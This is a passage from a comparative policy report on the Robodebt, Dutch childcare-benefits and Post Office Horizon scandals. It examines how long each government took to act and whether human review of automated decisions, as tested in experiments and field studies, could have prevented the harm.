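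Ministers attacked the critics and insisted that the system had not changed. They changed course only after two lawsuits. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought both in the Federal Court in 2019, first for Madeleine Masterton and then for Deanna Amato. DHS tried to end Masterton's case by recalculating her debt to zero, but it also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady pay. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Days later it settled with Amato and agreed to a court declaration in her favor. In May 2020 it promised refunds, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of the class action.

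An inquiry into how this had happened came only after a change of government. Labor promised one before the 2022 election and called it soon after winning, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, began in August 2022. She reported in July 2023, more than three and a half years after the government had given up averaging.

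### The Netherlands: from one agency's parents to the fall of a cabinet

In November 2010 the Dutch lower house asked the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies rather than from parents who had acted in good faith. The social affairs minister replied that the law did not allow it. In August 2013 officials at the same ministry warned that full recovery was a heavy penalty for unwitting parents, according to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of a parliamentary committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag.

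The ministry planned to pay childcare providers directly so that parents would no longer receive large advances. SZW (2020), the ministry's study of the warnings it had received, quotes a statement from 2014–17 that this would deal with the "painful" problem of people having to repay large sums they could hardly afford. The Tax Administration kept recovering money under the old rules in the meantime, and the government later dropped the plan.

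CAF 11, the antifraud team's eleventh investigation, was the case that eventually reached the newspapers. In 2014 the Tax Administration stopped the allowances of parents who used an agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, contested the decisions for years, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families. The television news service RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw made the affair national news in September 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for answers. In a debate in the lower house, Omtzigt pointed out that the suspicions against the agency dated from 2011 and that officials had resolved them in 2013, the year before the payments stopped.

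In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach, and in December the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned. The parliamentary committee questioned ministers and top officials under oath in November 2020 and published its report on December 17. Its chair, Chris van Dam, said that those involved could have chosen differently at several moments (*Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, 2020). The cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021. An election was due that March anyway, and the prime minister's party won the most seats.

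### The United Kingdom: a letter in 2000, a law in 2024

In December 2000, two months after the Post Office installed Horizon at his branch in Llandudno, Wales, Alan Bates wrote to it about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Around the same time, it was suing another sub-postmaster, Julie Wolstenholme. An independent expert in her case concluded that the equipment in her branch was defective. The Post Office settled with her, so no court ruled on the expert's opinion and other sub-postmasters did not hear of it.

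Bates contacted the trade magazine Computer Weekly in 2004. In May 2009, once it had found others with similar stories, the magazine published Rebecca Thomson's investigation into seven sub-postmasters' cases. The national press took little notice, but the article helped victims find one another. Many of them remembered helpline staff telling them that nobody else had this problem. Later that year Bates founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. James Arbuthnot, Jo Hamilton's member of parliament, brought together other members whose constituents had similar cases, and in 2012 the Post Office agreed to hire the forensic accountants Second Sight. The firm reported in 2013 that faults in Horizon had affected 76 branches. The Post Office dismissed the firm in 2015.

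Bates and 554 others then sued, with money from a commercial litigation funder. They won their first judgment in March 2019 and settled that December, but legal and funding costs took most of the settlement and left them about £20,000 each. The government set up an inquiry in September 2020 and gave it power to compel witnesses the following June. In January 2024 ITV broadcast a drama about the case, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, and in May Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions at once.

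### How long each government took

The table shows two lags, one measured from the earliest documented warning that the demands might be wrong or unfair and the other from the first press coverage. Both end when the government acted on the problem as a whole, not just corrected individual cases.

| | Australia | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | December 2014: government lawyers | November 2010: parliamentary motion | December 2000: Bates's letter |
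| First major press coverage | December 2016 | September 2018 | May 2009 |
| First adverse ruling | From 2016 in unpublished tribunal decisions; November 2019 in the Federal Court | Early wins in lower courts, often lost on appeal; October 2019 in the highest administrative court | March 2019 |
| Official inquiry | August 2022 | July 2020 | September 2020 |
| Political consequence | A new government, elected in May 2022, called the Royal Commission | A junior minister resigned in December 2019 and the cabinet in January 2021 | The prime minister promised a law to clear the victims in January 2024 |
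| Government action | November 2019: end of debts based on averaging alone | July 2020: law allowing exceptions and compensation | September 2020: inquiry; May 2024: law quashing convictions |
| Lag from first warning | 4 years 11 months | 9 years 8 months | 19 years 9 months to the inquiry; 23 years 5 months to the law |
| Lag from press coverage | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 10 months | 11 years 4 months to the inquiry; 15 years to the law |

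Counting from the officials' warning of August 2013 shortens the Dutch lag to 6 years 11 months. The British figures measure the wait for redress rather than how long the harm went on, since the Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting by 2015.

### Why courts, ombudsmen and parliaments did not stop it

Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal overturned Robodebts hundreds of times. According to Kyrou, who headed the tribunal when he gave his account, its members made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of income averaging and about 114 that accepted it. But these were first-tier decisions, which the tribunal made in private and did not publish. The Department of Human Services (DHS) corrected the debt in each case and kept averaging other people's income. An appeal to the second tier would probably have produced a public ruling, but DHS did not lodge one. In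 May 2018 an internal recommendation against appealing warned that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

In March 2017 the law professor Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, required DHS to answer questions of law and invited it to the hearing. DHS did not attend and left two of his questions unanswered. Carney ruled against averaging that month and four more times that year. In September he learned that the government was not renewing his appointment, after almost 40 years of service, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney published his argument in a law journal in 2018, which helped prompt DSS, the department responsible for welfare policy, to consult outside solicitors. They concluded in a draft that averaging was not permissible. DSS neither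 had the draft finalized nor acted on it.

The law required the head of DSS to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but nobody passed them on. The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling and that it was impossible to read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). So the tribunal could and did reverse individual debts, but its decisions did not change the rule that was producing them.

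The Australian and Dutch ombudsmen failed for different reasons. In Australia, DSS gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion supporting averaging and at first withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for it, officials falsely told him that DHS had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. He left the question of legality out of his April 2017 report, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, even when responding to a Senate committee that had criticized the scheme. The Dutch Ombudsman got the main point right and recommended compensation for the CAF 11 families, but he could not enforce it. Officials treated CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems they had already solved.

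Some Dutch parents won in lower courts, but the Tax Administration appealed and the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld full recovery. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, places part of the blame on the legislation. In 2004 the Council of State's own advisory division had recommended a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused. *Ongekend onrecht* recounts its view that the benefits office had to work like a machine and that exceptions would be sand in the gears. Parliament added only a narrow clause about people's assets, through an amendment Omtzigt had co-written.

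Members of parliament later had trouble finding out what was going on. Ministers withheld internal documents, saying they contained civil servants' personal opinions. The Tax Administration's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had described serious problems in a 2017 memo, but parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020. Because coalition majorities were narrow, governing parties discouraged their members from criticizing ministers. Omtzigt, who belonged to one of those parties, was unusual in doing so anyway. Most members had also wanted a crackdown, and both chambers unanimously passed a tougher antifraud law after the Bulgarian fraud.

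Investigators told the Dutch House of Representatives that ministers and top officials had received information on the separate problems fairly early, but did not see how they were connected until 2017.

British courts also saw the evidence one branch at a time. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so nobody tested Horizon's figures in their cases. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had failed to mention faults he knew about. The Post Office stopped using the engineer as a witness, but lawyers for those convicted did not see Clarke's advice until late 2020. Ministers treated the disputes as a matter for the state-owned company. In 2010 the responsible minister, Ed Davey, at first refused to meet Bates because he thought a meeting would serve no useful purpose.

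### The failure, the ruling, the report and the broadcast

The three failures departed from Birkland's definition because the harm built up slowly and because policymakers learned of them well before the public did. Officials used that time to settle awkward cases and keep adverse rulings and advice from the public.

Robodebt became public the fastest of the three scandals. Within about three months of the online system's full launch, journalists and campaigners had turned the complaints into one national story. Despite the attention, the government kept averaging people's incomes for almost three more years.

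The Amato case does not fit the definition well either. Government lawyers had privately concluded that averaging was indefensible, and the minister announced the government's retreat from it before the court made its declaration. The Royal Commission did more to create a shared public account, but by then the scheme was over and the refunds were largely complete. Its livestreamed hearings drew about 686,000 viewers in total.

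In the Netherlands, the strongest candidate for a disclosure that forced change is the parliamentary report of December 2020. Politicians and the public received it on the same day, and it brought down the government within a month. But by then the court had already changed its reading of the law and parliament had created a compensation scheme. The committee's assignment also excluded risk profiles that used nationality, so the report was mainly about harsh legislation, mass processing and deferential judges, and much less about the algorithm.

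In Britain, the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* brought the harm to wide public attention. It ran on four consecutive evenings from January 1, 2024, and about ten million people watched it. Most of what it showed had been on the public record since the court judgments of 2019 and 2021. On January 10 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the victims together. Until then each had needed a separate appeal, and the courts had overturned only 93 convictions. The law took effect on May 24.

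A television drama can be a focusing event only in Kingdon's broader sense, as a symbol that catches on, because the drama itself harms nobody. Unlike most symbols, it airs at a definite time, and for once ministers and voters were following the same account in the same week.

The drama was one of several reasons the government acted. The public inquiry had been hearing evidence for almost two years, a compensation bill was already before Parliament, and an election was due within about a year. In December 2023 the government's own advisory board on compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions. The drama made delay politically risky when ministers already had a remedy available. That remedy dealt with past convictions but did not change the presumption that computers are reliable.

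### What the campaigners wanted

Almost everyone already accepted that the state should not take money from people who do not owe it and that courts should not convict the innocent. Most of the campaigners appealed to these norms, so they were not norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Bates's alliance wanted the truth about Horizon, the money back and the convictions overturned, and many members also wanted executives prosecuted. González Pérez wanted her clients' allowances restored and compensation paid to them. After the Royal Commission reported, Wilkie called on the government to hold those responsible to account and reform Centrelink.

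The Australian Council of Social Service came closer to demanding human authority over automated decisions. In a 2016 letter, it objected that the government was adding penalties without establishing that it had contacted the person, and that Centrelink officers gave people too little help. However, its immediate request was to suspend one program.

Demands for general rules came mostly from lawyers, experts and human rights organizations, and mostly after governments had retreated. In two of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* also quotes her as writing that a trustworthy system "must be designed with human agency at its centre". In October 2021, nine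 months after the Dutch cabinet fell, Amnesty International called for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in fraud risk scores. In Britain, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists urged the Ministry of Justice to change how courts treat computer evidence. They wanted better disclosure of a system's known faults, which would help defendants challenge its figures but would not require a person to make any decision.

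Norm entrepreneurs depend heavily on names, as campaigners against female genital mutilation found. The nickname "Robodebt" put the blame on a machine. The Dutch usually speak of the *toeslagenaffaire*, or benefits affair, and the British of the Post Office scandal, and neither of these names suggests that software was involved.

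## Would human review have prevented the harm?

People already handled individual cases in the Dutch affair, at the Post Office and for part of Robodebt. Whether another human check of the software's results would have helped depends on what the reviewer could find out and change.

### What a reviewer could have changed in each case

The argument for human review is strongest for Robodebt, because DHS removed a check that had worked. Under the old process, an officer who opened the file of Ben, the warehouse worker in the earlier example, could have asked his employer for payroll records, seen that the job lasted 10 fortnights, and closed the case. The check also limited how many files DHS could process. If DHS had kept asking employers for records, it would have needed far more officers or left most of its Robodebt files unopened. Either way, most people who received averaged debts would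 probably have avoided them.

However, human involvement alone was not enough to prevent the harm. In the 2015 interim process, officers averaged the tax data themselves. BTW Media notes that later versions of the scheme involved staff more again, yet averaging continued until November 2019. The old check had worked because officers asked employers for evidence and used averaging only as a last resort.

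Some staff saw what was wrong with Robodebt. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained in writing that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A year later she emailed the head of the department, but her objections did not stop the scheme.

People who disputed a debt could get a human review, but the reviewers had little information or guidance. Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions from 2014 to 2017, told the Royal Commission that the debts no longer came with an explanation from the debt team. He also said that staff had no training in how to review them (Bannister, *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*). Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews in 2017, agreed at the hearings that income averaging could give inaccurate figures. But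 The New Daily (2023) reported that the view within the department was that staff could rely on tax data when they could not contact an employer. A reviewer who took that view would confirm a debt on the same evidence that had produced it.

If the Tax Administration's account is right, an official in the Dutch affair looked at every file before an allowance stopped, and the harm followed anyway. A more careful official could have told parents which document was missing, and that might have saved some families. But the mother in the earlier example, who could not prove €500 of her costs, would still have owed €10,000, because the official had no legal power to ask for less. Switching off the risk model would not have spared the parents in the CAF 11 case either, because people had started the investigation that put them under suspicion. Many families needed a milder rule, or an official with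 the power to make exceptions to the harsh one.

At the Post Office, people took part at every stage, from the first audit to the verdict. They had the power to override Horizon, since Post Office investigators and lawyers could have dropped any case and the juries could have acquitted. But some had no evidence that Horizon's figures might be wrong, and others had it and kept it from the defense. The expert in Julie Wolstenholme's case around 2003 and the accountants at Second Sight in 2013 were outsiders who examined the system, and both found problems. Having one more Post Office employee read the same printout would have prevented few of the convictions, but a similar outside check before each prosecution, by someone who could see Fujitsu's records, might have prevented many.

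### Rival diagnoses and their remedies

Investigators, academics and campaigners have offered at least five explanations of what went wrong. These overlap, but each leads to a different remedy.

The Royal Commission wrote that the decision to automate Robodebt and remove human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did", as Information Age reported. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the report's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. Moynihan values staff mainly as an early warning that a system is failing. He also proposes that any automatic decision to take money from someone should trigger a second review.

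The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme was more cautious in its recommendations than in its diagnosis. Its two recommendations on automation would give people a clear path to review and let independent experts see the algorithms, but neither would require a person to make the decision. By comparison, 13 of the 57 recommendations concern government lawyers and how they give, record and share advice.

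Those 13 make sense if the main fault was that Robodebt was illegal. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) traces the illegality to averaging, the reversed burden of proof and the lack of evidence for the debts. On this view, one lawyer with the power to stop the scheme at the start could have done more good than thousands of caseworkers. Macdonald reports that a policy official, David Mason, refused to support the proposal in November 2014 because the method was inconsistent with the legislation.

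The law is a fragile protection, though, because parliaments can change it. Carney imagines a scheme with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality. He doubts that the safeguards of the time would have ended it without a change of government. The Dutch affair came close to this, since for years the highest administrative court accepted full recovery as lawful.

The Royal Commission also blamed hostility toward people on welfare. In its overview, reprinted by barnoldlaw, it contrasted governments that provide support willingly with those that regard recipients as "a drag on the national economy", and it associated Robodebt with the second kind. Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the proposal, had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The budget package that contained Robodebt also paid for a fraud taskforce with seconded federal police officers. Moynihan calls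 this attitude a "clawback logic", in which recovering money becomes the purpose of the program and crowds out other values.

Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research center in Adelaide, said AI was not to blame for Robodebt, which he called "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (quoted in Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*). If hostility was the main problem, extra reviewers would achieve little, because they would work for the same ministers and toward the same savings targets.

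Critics point to discrimination mainly in the Dutch affair. The Dutch Data Protection Authority and Amnesty International both objected to the use of nationality in deciding whom to investigate. Human review might not have prevented this, because officials also used nationality in their own searches. Discrimination does not explain the size of the debts, since the all-or-nothing rule applied to Dutch citizens as well.

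A reviewer who depends on an institution for information can't correct problems that the institution conceals. In Robodebt and Horizon, some people in charge knew about the problems and hid them. The Robodebt Royal Commission, quoted in IDM, described "dishonesty and collusion". The Cabinet proposal for Robodebt falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the Department of Human Services assessed income. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely.

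| Diagnosis | Remedy it implies | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absent human judgment | A person examines the evidence before the agency demands money | The person has to apply a harsh rule |
| Illegality | Legal advice goes to Cabinet with the proposal; agencies pass adverse rulings to their leaders | Parliament makes the same scheme lawful |
| Hostile welfare policy | Agencies consult recipients' advocates and limit how far back they pursue debts | Software faults ruin people whom nobody set out to target, as at the Post Office |
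| Discrimination | Agencies stop selecting people by nationality and test whom their systems select | Everyone faces the same ruinous debts |
| Institutional dishonesty | Officials have a duty to disclose and keep records, and face penalties for misleading others | Officials sincerely believe in a faulty system |

The old check with employers would have stopped most of Robodebt's false debts, whatever ministers thought of welfare recipients. But ministers who wanted the savings had a strong reason not to bring it back. Changing the recovery rule would have helped the Dutch parents more than any check on the software, and disclosure mattered most for the sub-postmasters.

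### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss many of a machine's errors and reject a good deal of its correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, which means they rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice (20.8 ÷ 75) and 39 percent of the wrong advice (9.7 ÷ 25). They were right about 64 percent of the time, but would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always accepted the advice. Richer displays affected how often participants accepted the advice, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

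Experts may not do much better. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the assessments. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. They revised only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right, so spotting an error often did not lead to a correction.

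AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they cannot tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes an experiment with 876 participants, some of whom saw AI advice automatically. The advice cut the rate at which people withheld judgment by about 33 percentage points, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Raising the stakes reduced the loss of accuracy to about 13 points but did not make people significantly more willing to withhold judgment. An officer who had only an averaged income and no payslips would have been right to withhold judgment.

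Reviewers may also fail to notice discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that presented the results, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

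Training or selection may reduce some errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Among the public, 9.0 percent switched their answer to match a wrong recommendation, which the paper counted as automation bias, compared with 3.9 percent of the cadets. The cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice.

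Field studies are more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial at a US child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers had to decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomly chosen share of the 4,681 cases, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care. They did not have to consult or follow it.

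Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. The workers did not just investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on the current allegation and on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which they could not test directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically infeasible.

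*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The university had two similarly accurate models for predicting admission, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each applicant. A more favorable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission. The officers were therefore not rubber-stamping the score, but they may have mostly ignored it, and the result cannot show whether their decisions were good.

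Lee and colleagues summarize earlier field research with mixed results. Workers on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation to set harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

The field results may look better than the laboratory ones because the reviewers had information besides the score. The social workers had the details of the latest allegation, which the algorithm did not use, and the admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters. Both groups treated the score as one piece of evidence in a decision they were making anyway. The officers in the old Australian process were in a similar position because they had payroll records, but a Post Office prosecutor with only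 Horizon's figures was not. None of these field studies tested the harder task of challenging a debt that software had already calculated.

### What earlier research made of oversight and the Dutch scandal

In an earlier paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for a flawed tool.

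Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested human oversight in the Netherlands, where the benefits affair took place. In their first experiment, 605 participants judged teachers' performance. They received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which the researchers interpreted as no automation bias. This definition is narrower than the one in the West Point study, since people who trusted both sources too much would also have shown no bias.

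A second experiment, with 904 participants, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept an algorithm's or an expert's prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A biased reviewer can correct some of a machine's errors but let through those that match a stereotype.

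The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, a few weeks after the cabinet had resigned over the benefits affair. Again there was no automation bias, and this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that selective adherence was absent because the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because nobody had given civil servants the same test before the scandal. They might always have differed from the earlier participants, or they might have been more careful when answering a survey at that time without behaving differently at work. Even if the scandal did change them, they learned to be wary of ethnic stereotypes, which doesn't mean they came to believe that a person should have the final say.

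### When review can work

A serious objection that follows from Green's argument is that promising human review lets a government make a bad system look acceptable and then blame the reviewer when it fails. Many arrangements fit this description. If an officer had clicked "approve" on each averaged debt, Robodebt would have been no more accurate, and it would have been easier to defend. But the child protection trial shows that human reviewers can help under the right conditions. An agency that promises review should therefore have to show that its reviewers have time, information, authority to override the result, and no reason to fear using that authority.

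Time is the easiest of these to measure. At Robodebt's full pace, no realistic number of staff could have investigated the cases in the old way, so the government could not have kept a promise to review each one. An agency that cannot afford enough reviewers can, however, send out fewer demands.

The kind of information reviewers see matters as much as the amount. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked factual claims with help from an AI assistant. When they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on claims where the assistant was right. On claims where it was wrong, their accuracy was about the same as without help. Showing the verdict raised accuracy more when the assistant was right, but lowered it more when the assistant was wrong.

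*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing a model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked through smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers.

Default judgments in debt cases are one of the closest parallels to Robodebt. A court can order someone to pay because they did not respond to a lawsuit, much as DHS treated silence as grounds for a debt. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether creditors had met requirements such as documenting the balance and having the debtor's correct address. An assistant that cited the relevant evidence raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, reduced their errors about the balance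 owed by 62 percent, and cut their time by more than a quarter. So software can help a reviewer question a debt if it points to the documents, whereas Baker at Centrelink had a figure with no explanation.

Human review can prevent harm only if the reviewer has authority over the decision that causes it. Dutch officials could decide whether a parent's papers were complete, but they could not reduce a disproportionate debt. Such authority can't be taken for granted, since Australia later introduced a tool for assessing older people's care needs and gave assessors no power to override it.

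Even reviewers with the authority to override a system may not use it if they expect to suffer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not hurt an employee's career where managers measure staff by the number of cases they process. It also recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Centrelink did close to the opposite when an employee of more than 20 years, known to the Royal Commission as "Ms Smith", told her superiors that the debts might be wrong. The department formally cautioned her and barred her from serving customers with debt problems, according to Bannister.

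Her case is a reason to be careful about blaming automation bias. Taylor, Baker and Ms Smith did not trust the system, and training them to be more skeptical would not have helped, because their managers were the obstacle. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that officials trusted the system partly because people find uncertainty hard to tolerate, which may be true of some of them.

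Reviewers also need to see the right cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to assess AI in public services, points out that even with competent reviewers, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them. When reviewers keep correcting the same error, someone also has to change the rule that causes it. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officers' attention.

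An agency could test most of this before relying on it. It could plant false debts among real ones, as *EduPanel* did with assessments, and count how many its reviewers find and how many they cancel. Similarly, Green proposed in 2022 that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

### Why a fixed formula is easier to check than a learned model

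Robodebt's formula was a fixed rule, so anyone who knew it could test it by hand. A few lines of arithmetic on Ben's case are enough to expose the flaw. In 2014, lawyers could see that the method did not match the statute by comparing it with a description of the method, without needing an example.

A reviewer has much less to work with when the decision comes from a model that learns from past cases. Suppose a risk model flags 1,000 families, and 200 of them turn out to have made errors in their applications. An official who opens one of the files and finds nothing wrong has not shown that the model is mistaken, because it predicted only that errors would be more common among the flagged families. To find out whether the model works, or whether it singles out foreign nationals, someone has to compare results across thousands of files, including many that the model did not flag, and a caseworker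 cannot do that from a single file.

A reviewer may not even have a single correct score to check against. Lee and colleagues studied two admissions models that used the same features and method and had only slightly different training data. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. According to Information Age, the Royal Commission warned that more sophisticated AI could have "even more disastrous effects" than Robodebt, in part because it is harder to understand how and why complex systems go wrong.

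Learned models vary in this respect. The child protection tool used a form of regression, which adds up weighted factors. Grimon and Mills think it helped that workers clearly understood what went into the tool.

Horizon was conventional software with fixed rules, but it was still hard to check. Its faults, like the one at Dalmellington, appeared only in particular circumstances. A branch's printout could add up correctly and still include a transaction that never happened. To find the error, a reviewer needed the underlying transaction records and a list of known faults, and sub-postmasters had neither.

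Simple rules can also attract too much trust. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a rule-based tool that supports caseworkers' decisions. It warns that caseworkers may rely on the tool too heavily because they think it simply "implements the law" and so cannot have the biases of a system that learns from data. An agency may also fail to check a simple formula even when it has the means. DHS could have worked out the error rate of its averaging formula from years of old case files in which officers had established people's real earnings, but it launched the scheme without doing so.

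## What the Netherlands and the United Kingdom changed

Both governments did much more for the people they had harmed than about automated decisions in general. The Netherlands set up a public register of government algorithms and had its data protection authority coordinate their supervision, but its main legal reforms were still unfinished in late 2026. The United Kingdom cleared hundreds of people with a single law, but its courts still presume that computers work properly, and in 2025 Parliament loosened the limits on decisions that software makes alone.

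### Dutch redress and its delays

The Dutch parents and their lawyers wanted the allowances back and compensation for the families' losses. In December 2020, within a week of the publication of *Ongekend onrecht*, the cabinet promised every victim at least €30,000. The state later canceled victims' debts to public bodies, paid off many of their private debts and added payments for their children.

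After the flat sum comes a full assessment, in which a caseworker goes through the parent's file to establish what went wrong in each year. The parent can object to the outcome. Parents who lost more than the standard payments cover can then claim additional damages. Caseworkers had finished nearly all the full assessments by the start of 2026, according to the government progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), republished on 1848.nl, a website that carries parliamentary papers. That winter, the government opened MijnHerstel, a new route for claiming additional damages.

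The backlog is now in claims for additional damages. The government aimed to make every eligible parent a proposal by the end of 2027, but *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (1848.nl, 2026), a letter to parliament, acknowledges that this target is under pressure. Parents can also claim through a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. In September 2026 it was handling about 300 claims a month but needed to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At that pace, it would handle about 44 percent of the claims in time. In a set of parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) cited a 180-day wait before the foundation takes up a claim.

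The courts disagree about how to respond. In June 2026 the Council of State found that the benefits service had become stuck. Two district courts have continued to impose penalty payments on it, according to *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (Dagelijksestandaard.nl, 2026).

Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for the recovery operation, is the lawyer whose critical 2017 memo took more than three years to reach parliament in full. In October 2026, members of parliament complained that they saw no concrete action from her to speed up the operation (Nieuws.nl, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026). The cabinet had just sent parliament another bill on the subject, which would clarify the steps and deadlines that apply when municipalities help victims (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*,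 2026).

The state's liability may also be growing. In a judgment published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully toward one victim's three children, because it could have foreseen that the demands on their mother would harm them. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the state reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight years and that the mother lost her home twice. She later got back almost €200,000, all of which went to her debts. The children had received between €6,000 and €8,000 each. The court called the case exceptional even by the standards of the affair, and its interim ruling does not automatically apply to other children. On December 3, members of parliament from three parties asked Palmen about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

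### What the 2024 inquiry asked for

*Ongekend onrecht* covered one program. A second parliamentary committee, chaired by Michiel van Nispen, then spent two years investigating government fraud policy as a whole and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. The committee blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

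A member of parliament went over the committee's recommendations in a June 2026 debate, transcribed on 1848.nl. The committee wanted to reform the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how Dutch authorities make decisions, to give people more personal contact with officials. It also wanted better access to legal help and higher fees for the lawyers who provide it. The lower house added a right to make mistakes and a demand for plain language.

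More personal contact does not by itself give officials authority over decisions. An official who phones a parent may learn that a missing invoice is on its way and avoid falsely accusing the family, but still cannot reduce a disproportionate debt unless the law allows it.

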